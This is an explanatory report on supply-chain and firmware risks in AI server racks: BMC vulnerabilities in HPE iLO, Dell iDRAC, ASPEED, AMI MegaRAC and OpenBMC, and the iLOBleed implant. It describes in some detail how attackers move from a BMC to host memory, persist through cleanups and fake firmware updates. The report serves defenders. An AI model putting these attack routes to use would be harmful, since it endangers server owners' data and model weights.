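# Supply-chain compromise through server motherboard and rack hardware vendors

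## What is in an AI server rack and who makes it

A server is a computer that does work for other machines over a network, usually from a rack in a data centre. It carries one company's name, but many firms contribute to it, and many of its components are themselves small computers. Each of these runs firmware, software that is stored on the component and runs before the operating system or independently of it. A supply-chain compromise reaches the server's owner through one of the contributing firms' products, updates or coding mistakes.

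Attackers target firmware because it normally survives the cleanup of an infected machine. The owner usually wipes the disks and reinstalls the operating system, but neither step changes the code in a memory chip on the motherboard. An implant (malicious code or hardware that keeps hidden access) can therefore remain there, which security researchers call persistence.

### The parts that carry firmware

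Most servers contain the following, and all of them run code that their makers can update:

- The main processor, or CPU, runs the operating system and the owner's programs. UEFI firmware, the successor to the BIOS, starts the processor and loads the operating system.
- The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer on the motherboard, through which administrators control the server remotely, even when it is switched off.
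- Network cards connect the server to other machines. A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with processor cores and an operating system of its own.
- GPUs do the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Each has its own start-up firmware and its own memory, where the model sits while it runs.
- Drives store data, and a controller chip on each one runs firmware that decides where the data goes.
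- Power supplies turn mains electricity into the direct current that the other parts use, under the control of a small programmable chip.

The BMC has the widest reach. According to InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise*, it can open the server's console, change its hardware configuration and update its firmware while the operating system is down, and security software on that operating system may detect little of what the BMC does.

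A DPU comes close. In NVIDIA's reference design for its GB300 racks, all network traffic to the server first passes through a virtual switch running on the DPU's processor cores. The DPU also has its own BMC, which administrators can use to manage both the card and the server.

NVIDIA's boards also have a chip called an external root of trust. The checks on all other firmware start from a root of trust, which everyone assumes is correct. These chips run firmware too.

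### One rack, counted

NVIDIA's NVL72 products are racks that behave as a single machine. Thin drawers called trays take the place of separate servers, and a copper backplane called NVLink joins all 72 GPUs so that they work as one unit. NVIDIA's *Hardware*, the parts description for the DGX GB200 version, gives the contents of each tray, and NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components* does the same for the later GB300. Multiplying up gives these totals for a rack:

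| Part | GB200 NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute trays | 18 | 18 |
| NVLink switch trays | 9 | 9 |
| GPUs | 72 | 72 |
| CPUs | 36 | 36 |
| Cluster network adapters | 72 | 72 |
| BlueField-3 DPUs | 36 | 18 |
| BMCs | 71 | 53 |
| Drives in compute trays | 90 | 90 |
| Power shelves (power supplies) | 8 (48) | 8 (48) |
| Management switches | 2 | 2 |
| Firmware entries with a version number | about 800 | about 770 |

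A GB200 rack has 71 BMCs. Each compute tray has one, and so does each of its two DPUs, which makes 54. The nine switch trays add nine. The eight power shelves add eight more, since each has a BMC port, according to NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*. The GB300 total is lower because each compute tray has only one DPU. Neither total includes the host management controller, a second management chip on each compute tray that shares the work with the BMC. Two switches in the rack connect the BMCs of the trays and DPUs to the management network, which operators should keep separate from the network that carries the workloads.

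The firmware figure comes from sample printouts in NVIDIA's update guides, which list the version of each component's firmware. *Compute Tray Firmware Update Process* shows 33 entries for a GB200 compute tray, covering the UEFI firmware, the BMC, the CPUs and GPUs, the network cards, the root-of-trust chips and several programmable logic chips that do low-level jobs on the boards. *NVLink Switch Firmware Update Process* shows 15 for a switch tray. *PowerShelf Platform Update Examples* shows nine for a power shelf made by Delta, six of them for individual power supplies. Eighteen compute trays, nine switch trays and eight power shelves therefore have 594 + 135 + 72 = 801 entries. For the GB300, *GB300 NVL Update Examples* shows 32 entries per compute tray. Its switch trays have one entry fewer than the GB200's, so the total is 774.

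Both numbers are best read as rough counts of the places in one rack where somebody would have to check that the right version is present. They are too low because the printouts omit the compute trays' drives, the DPUs' own BMCs, the management switches and, on the GB300, the four main network adapters in each tray. The number of different programs is far smaller, since all 72 GPUs run the same code and a few entries hold configuration data rather than code. On the GB200, about a fifth of the places (some 170) belong to the root-of-trust chips, which check the others.

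NVIDIA's *Overview* of the update process lists only ten files for the whole rack: two for the compute trays, two for the network cards and DPUs, four for the switch trays and two for the power shelves. If the compute trays accepted an altered file for their BMCs, it could reach all 18 trays in one round of maintenance, along with every other rack the operator updates that day. Operators also have limited room to hold back part of a rack from an update. In its GB300 release notes, NVIDIA (2026) tells owners to move every component in the rack to the same release or a later one, because a recovery feature of the NVLink connections may misbehave otherwise.

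"NVL72" fixes the number of GPUs in a rack, but the rack's builder decides a fair amount of the rest. NVIDIA's parts list includes the pipes and manifolds that carry liquid through the rack but no cooling unit. Supermicro, which sells its own GB200 NVL72, offers one 250 kW unit inside the rack, a 1.3 MW unit that stands in the row and serves several racks, or equipment that releases the heat into the air. A rack can therefore contain one cooling unit or none. The number of power shelves also varies, and Lenovo Press lists six or eight for Lenovo's version of the GB300 rack.

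The successor, Vera Rubin NVL72, has the same basic design. NVIDIA again lists 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and nine NVLink switches, with 18 newer DPUs and twice as many network adapters. 박 (2026), in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*, reported from NVIDIA's December conference in Washington that shipments had passed 1,000 racks a month.

### Who supplies what

NVIDIA designs the GPUs, CPUs, network adapters and switch chips in these racks but does not fabricate them. TSMC, for example, makes the Vera CPU. Other firms make the memory, and a given firmware version may not work with every maker's modules. According to NVIDIA's GB300 release notes, systems with Micron or Hynix modules will not start on one version of the UEFI firmware unless the owner applies a patch.

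Two racks of the same model can run power shelf firmware from different companies. NVIDIA's update tool supports power shelves from four makers (Delta, LiteOn, Megmeet and Flex), and the set of firmware entries differs by maker.

The BMC chip usually comes from a specialist, most often ASPEED or Nuvoton, both Taiwanese. Its firmware often comes from a firmware supplier, which licenses BMC or UEFI code to server makers. AMI and Insyde are the best-known suppliers, though some makers instead build on OpenBMC, an open-source project. An original design manufacturer (ODM) then designs and builds the server for other companies to sell or use under their own names. Quanta, Foxconn, Wiwynn and Inventec are large ODMs. Branded vendors such as Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Supermicro and Gigabyte sell the servers and provide customer support. An integrator may assemble the machines into a working system, and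 a cloud operator may buy that system and rent it out.

In 2019, the firmware security firm Eclypsium followed one such chain, starting from a 2014 Lenovo server with an ASPEED management chip. Its researchers traced the BMC firmware, and two serious flaws in it, to Avocent, a supplier that later became part of Vertiv. Gigabyte had used the same firmware in many of its own servers. It also sold motherboards to smaller integrators, so the flaws reached machines sold by Acer, AMAX, Bigtera, Ciara, Penguin Computing and sysGen. The researchers observed that most hardware vendors do not write their own firmware and often use licensed code with little modification.

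The AI racks involve many of the same firms, and the roles overlap. For the rack built around the Vera CPU alone, 聯合新聞網's *仁寶出頭天 躋身輝達鏈* (2026) names Dell, HPE and Lenovo as partners next to the ODMs Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Wiwynn, Inventec and Compal. Compal, a latecomer to the business, is adding capacity for AI servers in Taiwan, Vietnam and Texas, so two orders from the same maker may be assembled in different countries. NVIDIA designs the chips, sells complete racks under its DGX name and publishes designs for others. In October 2026 it gave its Vera Rubin rack and compute tray designs to the Open Compute Project, an industry body for shared hardware designs, as IT-Online's *Nvidia opens Vera Rubin architecture to help scale AI factories* (2026) reported. Shared designs make it easier for new builders to enter the market, but a mistake in the design would reach all of them.

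More of the assembly now happens before delivery. ASUS (2026) describes testing each server and then the full rack, with checks of the BIOS and BMC, repeated power cycles, stress tests and NVIDIA's own diagnostics. These tests check that the rack works, and a competent implant would not stop it from working. NVIDIA has since announced DSX POD, a design for whole containers of Vera Rubin equipment that partners cable, pipe and test at the factory. NVIDIA expects this to cut the time from delivery to operation at a prepared site from six months to as little as 14 days. This means fewer contractors have access to open machines on site, but the buyer also has fewer chances to look inside them.

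The operators are at the end of the supply chain. 钛媒体's *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录* lists CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius among those already running Vera Rubin racks. An AI developer who rents from an operator normally has no contract with the ODM, the firmware supplier or the maker of the power shelves, and must rely on the operator to have vetted them.

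### Three kinds of compromise

People use "supply-chain attack" for several different events, which call for different defences. Three need separate names.

An altered product is one that somebody deliberately changed before the buyer used it. The change may be an extra chip, a modified board or modified firmware, and it may happen in the factory, in transit (called interdiction) or at a reseller.

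A subverted vendor is a company whose systems an attacker has broken into. The attacker may tamper with the code the vendor builds, steal the keys it uses to sign updates, or take over the server that customers download updates from. The customer's hardware may arrive unaltered and be compromised later through an update the customer has good reason to trust.

An inherited flaw is a defect in a supplier's code or design that appears in every product built on it. The Avocent case is an example. In Eclypsium's account, the supplier made mistakes and its customers passed them on, but nobody planted anything. An outsider who exploits such a defect attacks the server's owner directly, often years after delivery.

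Inherited flaws are therefore a supply-chain risk without being a supply-chain attack. Counting every exploited BMC bug as a supply-chain attack makes such attacks look common and makes the evidence for tampered hardware look much stronger than it is. Incidents are better classified by where the hostile act took place, whether on the product before it went into use, inside the vendor's systems, or at the customer's own site.

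The test does not settle every case. A programmer at a supplier could write a deliberate weakness that looks like an ordinary bug, and the code alone would rarely reveal the intent. An attacker may also combine methods, for example by stealing a vendor's source code to find flaws the vendor never noticed. Without evidence of intent, the cautious course is to class a defect as an inherited flaw and reclassify it if new evidence warrants.

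### What attackers could want, and who has the means

An AI cluster offers an attacker four main things.

The most valuable data in a rack may be the model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. Anyone who has them can run the model without its developer. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. The GPUs in a single GB300 compute tray have a total of 1,152 GB of memory, and those in the full rack have about 20.7 TB. One rack can therefore hold all of such a model in working form, and an intruder with sufficient access to that rack could copy the weights without access to the rest of the data centre.

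The second thing an attacker could steal is data: training sets, users' prompts, and the documents that customers send to be processed. Some of it will be stored on the compute trays' local drives. In NVIDIA's DGX GB200, each tray has four drives for cached data, with a total capacity of about 15 TB.

Sabotage of training is harder to assess. An attacker might slow a run, spoil it or bias its result, and would want the cause to look like an ordinary fault. For example, NVIDIA's GB300 release notes describe an accidental counter overflow in GPU firmware, since fixed, that could hang the GPU driver after about 67 days of continuous running. An operator who met a deliberate fault of this type might well spend weeks looking for a bug. Changing what a model learns without anybody noticing would take far more knowledge of the training process than stopping a run, and would be hard to do from firmware.

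An outage is the easiest aim for an attacker to achieve. Eclypsium's researchers warned that malicious firmware on the BMCs they studied could disable a server permanently unless its owner rewrote the memory chip by hand. A criminal could use this for extortion, and a hostile state could use it to take away computing capacity at a time it chose.

The three kinds of compromise require quite different means. Altering a product takes physical access to the goods, an implant made for that exact board, and some idea of which crate is going to which customer. Intelligence services are the obvious candidates, since they can recruit or compel factory workers on their own territory and divert shipments that cross it. A dishonest employee or reseller could do it on a small scale. Criminal groups could also do it in principle, but they have cheaper ways to make money.

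Many more actors are able to breach a vendor. Criminals often break into companies to steal files and demand ransom, and a server maker's office network is no harder to enter than others of its size. Turning the breach into malicious firmware is harder and takes patience more typical of states, because the intruder has to reach the build or signing systems, write code that works on the target hardware, get it past the vendor's tests and stay unnoticed until customers install it.

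Inherited flaws require the least from an attacker, because the supplier has already introduced them and published research may explain where they are. The attacker only has to reach a vulnerable machine. According to InfoQ, weaknesses that researchers documented in 2013 in IPMI, the older standard interface for managing BMCs, still matter because operators leave the interfaces exposed and the passwords weak. On the servers that Eclypsium examined, an attacker needed only administrator rights on the machine itself. A customer who rents a whole physical server (bare-metal rental) has those rights from the start, so ordinary criminals can carry out this kind of compromise, as can the previous tenant if the hardware is badly protected.

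## How control of the management controller becomes control of the server

Eclypsium's researchers needed only administrator rights on a server to take over its BMC. An attacker can also start from the BMC and take over the server. Both are possible because the BMC is a complete second computer, joined to the main one by several electrical connections. The main computer, called the host, consists of the processors, their memory and the operating system that runs the owner's programs.

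### A second computer on the motherboard

HPE's BMC, Integrated Lights-Out (iLO), is among the best studied. Firmware Security's *iLo4_toolbox* (2018) quotes researchers who took apart the fourth generation, iLO 4, and found that it has its own ARM processor, flash chip, memory chip and network interface. It runs an operating system from Green Hills that is unrelated to the host's. Dell (iDRAC), Lenovo (XCC), Supermicro, H3C and Huawei have their own BMCs, many of which run Linux.

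Standby power feeds the BMC as soon as the server is plugged in. Moore explains in *Lights Out*, the slides for an August 2026 Black Hat talk, that the BMC accepts logins before the host has run any code. It keeps running after the host shuts down, and only disconnecting the mains stops it. Some vendors document commands that read the host processor's registers while the host is off. Amnpardaz, an Iranian security firm, complained in The Hacker News' *HP Rootkit Data Wiping Attacks* (2021) that there was no way to completely disable iLO, HPE's BMC.

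The BMC also keeps its own user accounts, separate from those of the operating system. IPMI requires the BMC to calculate a code from the user's actual password at each login, so the BMC must store every IPMI password in recoverable form. An intruder with full control of the BMC can therefore usually recover the passwords. The number of other machines this endangers depends on where the maker put the decryption key. According to Moore, Lenovo keeps a separate key in a secure chip on each board, whereas Supermicro built one key into its firmware, so anyone with a copy of that firmware can decrypt the password file of any server that runs it.

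### From the BMC to the host

The BMC's ordinary features are enough to take over a server. An administrator who logs in to the BMC can use the console, update firmware, turn the host off and on, attach a disk image over the network as if it were a USB drive, and start the host from it. An attacker with the same login can therefore run an operating system of their choosing on the machine, with the owner's drives attached. The restart may attract attention, and encrypted drives would stay unreadable if the key is kept elsewhere.

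Accounts without administrator privileges can also have substantial control over the server. IPMI has four privilege levels, Callback, User, Operator and Administrator, and Moore checked the vendors' firmware for the level each command requires. Operator was enough to control the host's power on 24 of the 25 products he compared. The host's serial console, a text connection that many administrators use to log in, required only Callback on 19 of 22. He cautions that a device may enforce a stricter level than its firmware registers.

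Server makers add their own commands to the management controller's standard set. Moore's inventory of commands that affect the host has 1,498 entries from 19 vendors, and 252 of them directly reach the processor, its memory or its BIOS chip. Six vendors include commands for a management link on AMD processors, and these commands let a User-level account change thermal and power limits. If an attacker lowered these limits, the owner might notice only that the server had become slower.

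Dell's BMC, the iDRAC, presents virtual disks to the host's UEFI firmware at start-up, and the host's processor runs Dell's maintenance software from them before the operating system loads. Dell documents this feature, and Moore infers from the design that whoever controls the iDRAC can replace that software.

The stealthiest route is through the host's memory. Many devices in a server can use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write memory without involving the processor. If the BMC can do this, an attacker can copy secrets from a running server or change its operating system without a restart, a login or any software on the host.

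Gazet, Perigaud and Czarny (2018), in *Subverting your server through its BMC*, used direct memory access (DMA) from iLO 4, HPE's management controller, to take complete control of the host's operating system. Perigaud, Gazet and Czarny (2019), in *Riding the lightning*, planned a demonstration on a host running up-to-date Ubuntu Linux, in which they would copy the kernel out of memory and overwrite parts of it with their own code. Moore credits Czarny, Gazet and Guinet with using the technique in 2019 to recover the NotPetya malware's encryption keys from the memory of a locked server. Synacktiv later connected iLO 4 to PCILeech, an existing tool for memory attacks, in *Using your BMC as a DMA device*. Nicolas Iooss read host memory from an iDRAC, Dell's management controller, in 2019.

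The evidence is weaker for ASPEED's chips, which many other server makers use. In a companion deck also titled *Lights Out*, Moore describes his ASPEED attack as close but unfinished. On the AST2400 and AST2500, the BMC can start a memory transfer by itself, but the transfer reaches only the lowest 4 GB. On the newer AST2600, he found a way to write to the host's memory but not read it.

The main defence against DMA is the IOMMU, a unit that limits which memory addresses each device may use (Intel calls its version VT-d). Moore found that it restricts ASPEED's chips but has two weaknesses. A BMC that can alter the host's BIOS settings may be able to start the server with the IOMMU off. Some hypervisors, the programs that divide a server into virtual machines, also map the BMC's graphics device or neighbouring devices into a virtual machine's memory, which lets the BMC reach that memory. An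 owner who relies on the IOMMU should therefore check after each restart that it is still on.

### From the host to the BMC

Most motherboards provide an in-band channel, a direct link that does not use the network, through which software on the host can read temperatures from the BMC or change its settings. The most common type is KCS. On many designs, the BMC accepts commands over KCS without a BMC password and gives the sender administrator privileges. On these designs, anyone with administrator rights on the host (root, on Linux) can create a BMC account, change a password or install firmware.

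HPE's own channel, CHIF, has the same property, and a label in iLO 4's firmware reads "AutoLogin". This is convenient when one organisation owns both the host and the BMC. In bare-metal rental, the customer has root on the host but the provider is supposed to control the BMC, so the provider has to close the channel.

OpenBMC can restrict the in-band channel to listed commands, but the owner must turn this filter on. Lenovo lets the owner choose the privilege level. Moore recommends disabling the channel and blocking the drivers that host software uses to reach it. Blocking the drivers alone is weak protection because an intruder with root can usually load them again, so the setting on the BMC matters more.

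A filter on KCS does nothing about a lower-level route. In January 2019, Smith, Jeffery and Stanley disclosed Pantsdown, listed as CVE-2019-6260 in the public register of security flaws. ASPEED's BMC chips have an internal bus that connects the BMC's processor to its memory and its flash controller, and ASPEED built four bridges from outside onto this bus:

- one through the low-speed connector that links the BMC to the host's chipset
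- one through the graphics device that the BMC presents to the host
- one through a DMA engine
- one through a serial port intended for debugging.

If a bridge is open, root on the host can read or write any address in the BMC, including the memory of its running Linux system and the chip that holds its firmware. The attacker needs no BMC account, opens no session and sends no traffic over the management network, so the access does not appear in login records or network monitoring.

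The bridges are part of the chip, so a server maker cannot remove them, but its firmware can switch each one off. ASPEED shipped the AST2400 and AST2500 with the bridges on, and Moore's companion deck adds the AST2600. Every server maker that left this default unchanged passed on the Pantsdown flaw, and server makers kept selling affected parts for years after the disclosure. Moore also warns in the deck that the bits that secure the BMC can be cleared later, so a single check at delivery is not enough.

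An attack on the BMC can also start from another part in the server, rather than from the host or the network. The BMC uses a platform management bus to identify network cards, power supplies, GPUs and the board behind the drives. Each part sends back a description of itself and the description's length. Moore found that some BMC firmware uses these lengths without checking them and can write past the end of its own memory buffers, and that a part needs no credential beyond being on the bus. A counterfeit card, or a second-hand one with altered firmware, could attack the BMC this way. This attack is again inferred from the code, but it is the route most directly relevant to hardware suppliers.

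### What researchers have demonstrated on each vendor's hardware

Moore's team tested nine physical servers, of five models from two vendors. They also ran six firmware images from four vendors in an emulator and analysed many others by reading their code. A flaw that works in an emulator probably works on the real machine, but the route from the BMC into the host depends on the board's wiring and BIOS settings, which an emulator does not reproduce well. Moore says that chained bugs often give administrator or root access on the BMC, that replacing the firmware is hard, and that reaching the host is harder still.

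| Controller | Demonstrated | Unfinished or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| HPE iLO 4 | Reading and writing host memory; running code on the BMC without a login; implants, both in the laboratory and in real attacks | – |
| HPE iLO 5 | Installing altered firmware from the host despite secure boot | An implant in a real attack |
| Dell iDRAC | Reading host memory | Running code on the host through Dell's start-up disks |
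| ASPEED AST2400 and AST2500 | Host access to all BMC memory | BMC access to host memory below 4 GB |
| ASPEED AST2600 | Host access to BMC memory | BMC writes to host memory |

The iLO 5 entry matters because HPE had added secure boot to that generation, with checks starting from the chip itself. Airbus Seclab's *ilo4_toolbox* describes a logic error (CVE-2018-7113) in one of the later checks. The researchers exploited the error to install firmware with a harmless change to the login service's greeting, proving that altered code would run.

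### The shared network port

Many boards let the BMC share the host's network socket, cable and switch port instead of using its own, although network diagrams usually show the two as separate. When they share, the BMC sends its traffic through the host's network card over a link called NC-SI. The card separates the two streams by hardware address and by VLAN, a label that divides one physical network into several.

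Because the server and the BMC share one switch port, access rules written for the server also apply to the BMC. If the server is on the public internet, the BMC may be too, and neither the network diagram nor the cabling will show it.

The board's designer decides whether the BMC can share the server's network connection. If it can, a single IPMI command can switch the BMC between shared and dedicated modes. Moore found that this command requires Administrator privilege on Dell, Lenovo and Cisco servers but only Operator privilege on Huawei's. An intruder with root on the host could probably send the same command over the in-band channel, moving the BMC from the management network onto the server's own.

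Moore, whose 2026 scan found BMCs on many public addresses, recommends a dedicated management port for each server. A dedicated port still leaves the BMC exposed to its own host. Besides the in-band channel, many servers have an internal network link between the BMC and the host. This link does not pass through a switch, so a firewall between networks cannot block it. Amnpardaz noted that an attacker can infect iLO from the host's operating system even with the management cable unplugged.

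### What a cleanup leaves behind

Each step of a normal cleanup rewrites only some of the server's storage:

| Step | What it replaces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Reinstalling the operating system | The contents of the host's disk | BMC firmware, accounts and settings; UEFI firmware |
| Fitting a new disk | The disk | The same |
| Unplugging the server | The BMC's working memory | Everything in flash |
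| Updating the UEFI firmware | The UEFI code | BMC firmware, accounts and settings |
| Updating the BMC firmware | The BMC's code, if the update really takes place | UEFI firmware; often the BMC's accounts and settings |

The condition in the last row matters because the BMC normally updates itself. Synacktiv's *Turning your BMC into a revolving door* (2018) describes the sequence on iLO. The new file arrives from the host or through the web page. A program in the running firmware checks its format and signature, the kernel makes further checks, and another program writes the file to flash. If the running firmware is malicious, it can accept the file, report success and write nothing.

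Even a genuine firmware update may not secure the BMC. Moore reports a flaw in about four generations of one vendor's servers that lets an attacker with access hide code in an unsigned backup of the BMC's settings. Once somebody restores that backup, the BMC runs the code at every start. The code leaves the firmware unchanged and survives a reset to factory settings.

Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* notes that iLO can update the host's UEFI firmware. An attacker who controls iLO could therefore also put an implant in that firmware. If only the BMC were cleaned, the UEFI implant would still run at the next boot and could reinfect the BMC if the board gave it enough access.

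Researchers were demonstrating this kind of persistence by 2018. *The Unbearable Lightness of BMC*, a Black Hat paper from that year, describes hiding inside the BMC's operating system to survive firmware updates. The same year, Gazet and colleagues concentrated on iLO's update mechanism because they wanted to know whether iLO could resist a long-term compromise of its firmware. The first known case outside a laboratory followed within about two years.

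### JungleSec and iLOBleed

Criminals had used BMCs as a way into servers before anybody found an implant in one. According to Eclypsium, the JungleSec ransomware of 2018 entered through IPMI and spread its payload from there. An attack like this needs the BMC only for access, because the ransom depends on the host's data. Moore calls CVE-2017-12542, a flaw in iLO 4, the most exploited iLO bug and dates attacks on it to the same period. Eclypsium later found 44 iLO controllers on the internet with obvious signs of ransomware on their login screens.

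iLOBleed, by contrast, stayed in the BMC. Amnpardaz, which is based in Tehran, published its analysis on 28 December 2021 and described incidents going back to 2020. The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* (2021) reports that the attackers had hidden in iLO so as to survive reinstallation of the operating system. All the known victims were in Iran, as Critical Insight's *The ILOBleed Vulnerability and IPMI Network Security* notes, and Amnpardaz did not name them.

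The implant was a modified copy of HPE's iLO 4 firmware, with one malicious module added and several original modules altered. According to IT World Canada's account of the Amnpardaz report, iLO 4 has no secure boot mechanism with a trusted key embedded in the hardware. The controller therefore ran the altered firmware once it was in the flash chip.

Amnpardaz observed the implant wiping the server's disks at intervals, so an administrator who reinstalled the operating system would lose everything again some time later. It also observed the implant blocking firmware updates. When an administrator uploaded a new version, the implant imitated the upgrade, added matching log entries and displayed the new version number in the web console.

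The forgery's one visible mistake was that the implant changed iLO's version number but not its web pages, which HPE had redesigned between versions. Eclypsium reproduces an example in which an infected controller showed version number 2.55 but had the login page of version 2.30. IT World Canada expected the attackers to correct this quickly, which would make the clue of little use against later versions of the implant. Amnpardaz discovered the implant while investigating servers whose disks the attackers had wiped, and it thought the wiping was a blunder. An intruder who had only read data might have stayed hidden for much longer.

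Nobody has established who was responsible or how the implant got onto the servers. Amnpardaz thought the cost pointed to a well-funded group, probably a state. That is plausible, but researchers had already published much of the necessary work on iLO 4. Amnpardaz suggested that the intruder may have attacked outdated iLO firmware over the network or from a host they already controlled.

HPE and Amnpardaz disagreed about how well customers were protected. HPE's advisory, reproduced by BugZero, lists only iLO 4 as affected, and HPE said that the attackers had exploited CVE-2017-12542, a flaw in iLO's web server that it had fixed in 2017. Synacktiv advised owners at the time to install version 2.54 or later. *DIVD-2021-00039* (Hulshof, 2021), a case file from the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, similarly recommends the latest official release.

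In January 2022 a member of Amnpardaz replied on HPE's customer forum, in the thread *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022), that patching was not enough. If a controller is already infected, the implant fakes the update without installing it. Updating before infection does not guarantee protection either, because HPE's servers allowed owners to go back to older firmware. An attacker with sufficient access could install a vulnerable version, infect it, and make the controller display the new version number. iLO 5 has a setting that prevents such downgrades, but it was off by default, and iLO 4 had no equivalent.

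HPE was right that the 2017 update closed the known flaw, and Amnpardaz was right that owners cannot tell from the update whether a given controller is clean. Amnpardaz also claimed to have seen attacks on fully patched servers up to the iLO 5 generation, but this claim is weaker because it appears in a forum post without supporting detail. Amnpardaz said that owners had no trusted way to check iLO's firmware directly, and it released a free scanner later that month.

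The evidence suggests that the servers were compromised at the customers' own sites, so iLOBleed was not a supply-chain attack as defined earlier. But a dishonest reseller or factory worker could install the same kind of implant before delivery. The buyer would then receive a server that reports the latest firmware version, and installing the vendor's updates on arrival would have no effect.

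## How one supplier's flaw reaches many brands of server

HPE writes iLO's firmware itself, so the flaws that made iLOBleed possible affected only HPE's servers. Many other server makers start from a supplier's code or an open-source project and inherit its flaws. Each maker then has to release its own corrected firmware before its customers can install the fix.

### Avocent MergePoint

The BMC firmware that Eclypsium traced from a Lenovo server back to Avocent in 2019 was MergePoint EMS. Both flaws were in its update routine. The first was that the routine did not check for a digital signature, which proves that a file comes from its maker. Moore lists the case under "CRC32 updates". CRC32 is a checksum that reveals accidental damage, but anyone who alters a file on purpose can calculate a matching checksum. The second flaw let an administrator on the host insert extra commands into the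 update process, and the BMC ran them.

The flaws had reached six smaller brands, including Penguin Computing, through Gigabyte's motherboards. A fix for a Penguin Computing server would therefore normally pass through Gigabyte and Penguin Computing before the owner could install it. The owner was also unlikely to hear about the problem early, because a Lenovo security notice about the same code would not normally name Penguin Computing.

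### AMI MegaRAC

AMI sells its BMC firmware as MegaRAC. TechSpot reported in 2023 that it was in millions of devices and named 14 companies that ship it, including Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Quanta, Huawei and NVIDIA. Eclypsium has published flaws in MegaRAC since 2022 in a series called BMC&C.

The first part, in December 2022, included a built-in password for a login with full privileges and a way to run code on the BMC through Redfish, the newer standard interface for managing BMCs. In July 2023 Eclypsium added an authentication bypass (CVE-2023-34329) and a code injection flaw (CVE-2023-34330). It warned that an attacker could exploit them over the network through Redfish or from a compromised host. Its researchers had found them by reading AMI source code that criminals stole from Gigabyte and leaked.

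The 2023 bypass worked by forging a header, a line of information sent with a web request, because MegaRAC's login check relied on that header even though the sender can set it to anything. According to Moore, the next bypass, CVE-2024-54085, also needs only one forged header. So a second error of the same type was still in AMI's code, or was added to it, after the first became public.

The new flaw received 10.0, the highest possible severity score. Eclypsium confirmed in *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* that an outsider could create an administrator account on HPE's Cray XD670, a GPU server, running what was then the latest firmware. HPE's better-known servers use iLO, but this one runs AMI's code, so a buyer cannot tell from the brand which firmware is on the BMC.

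| Date | Event | Days after AMI's patch |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2024 | Eclypsium has found the flaw, which receives a number from the 2024 series | – |
| 11 March 2025 | AMI releases its patch to server makers | 0 |
| 18 March 2025 | Eclypsium publishes its findings | 7 |
| 20 March 2025 | HPE releases its fix | 9 |
| 17 April 2025 | Lenovo releases its fix | 37 |
| 25 June 2025 | The US cybersecurity agency CISA confirms attacks | 106 |

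Server owners could not install AMI's 11 March patch directly. HPE and Lenovo first had to build it into their own firmware, test it and publish it, and owners then had to schedule a restart of their BMCs. For four weeks after HPE's release, owners of affected Lenovo machines had no fix to install, although Eclypsium had already published a description of the flaw.

Other makers were slower to fix the flaw. *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets*, a press report published after CISA's announcement, named ten companies known to use the affected product line and said only some had released patches. Seven of the ten also appear in TechSpot's 2023 list. HPE and Lenovo are not among the ten, although both had already released fixes. An owner can use such lists to decide which suppliers to ask, but a brand's absence from them does not show that its servers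 are unaffected.

### What is known about the attacks on MegaRAC

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws that attackers have used. runZero, the network inventory company that Moore co-founded, reported in *Latest AMI MegaRAC BMC vulnerabilities* that CISA added CVE-2024-54085 to the catalogue on 25 June 2025 and that there was evidence of active exploitation.

The listing carries some weight because CISA verifies outside reports of how attackers exploited a flaw before it adds an entry. The flaw must also have a CVE number and, in most cases, an available patch. The host of an Eclypsium podcast gave this account, recalling a description by Tod Beardsley, who worked on the catalogue before moving to runZero.

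CISA has not published who carried out the attacks, when they began, how many servers they reached or whether the intruders left anything behind in the firmware. Eclypsium named five hacking groups working for the Chinese government as the most likely culprits because they had previously exploited firmware or held long-term access to valuable targets. This is an informed guess based on the groups' capabilities, with no published evidence from the attacks to support it. The listing supports the claim that somebody has exploited this inherited flaw, but it is not evidence that anyone tampered with AMI's code or with a server before delivery.

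Moore describes CVE-2024-54085 as the first BMC flaw in the catalogue. So the catalogue did not yet list CVE-2017-12542, the iLO 4 flaw that attackers had been using for years, and an owner who patched only listed flaws would have left it open.

### OpenBMC

Several makers now build on OpenBMC, whose source code anyone can read and copy. Kerner's *Out of band, out of mind* lists Supermicro's newest generation, NVIDIA's BlueField cards, Intel and Google as users. Moore adds Dell and H3C, and expects more makers to follow. This matters especially for AI racks because about half of the BMCs in a GB200 NVL72 rack belong to its BlueField DPUs.

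Google's researchers found a serious flaw in OpenBMC's IPMI code in 2021 (CVE-2021-39296, severity 10.0). According to the vulnerability database Vulners, an attacker could use malformed IPMI messages to bypass authentication and take full control of the system. Intel published its own advisory for the same flaw.

In August 2026, Moore presented new flaws at the Black Hat and DEF CON security conferences. On 15 September, Moore's company disclosed a critical authentication bypass and a privilege escalation in OpenBMC's IPMI code. According to Kerner, a login-handling error behind the bypass could make the BMC check a login attempt against a default key written into OpenBMC's code instead of the account's real password. Anyone can read that key because the code is public. Any maker that copied this part of OpenBMC unchanged also copied the flaw.

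A separate OpenBMC flaw lets a user with read-only rights become an administrator of the BMC. *This Power System update is being released to address CVE-2026-7868* lists the affected versions of IBM's Power server firmware and the version that fixes the flaw. Each maker has to identify these versions for its own firmware, so the owner of a different OpenBMC-based server could learn little from IBM's version numbers and would have to ask that server's maker.

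Whether open code is safer than AMI's licensed code is debatable. Outsiders can audit OpenBMC without waiting for leaked source code, and an owner with the exact source for a given server can check whether it includes a fix. But AMI knows which companies hold a licence and can send them a patch before it announces the flaw. The maintainers of an open-source project may not know who has copied their code, and their public fix also shows attackers where to look.

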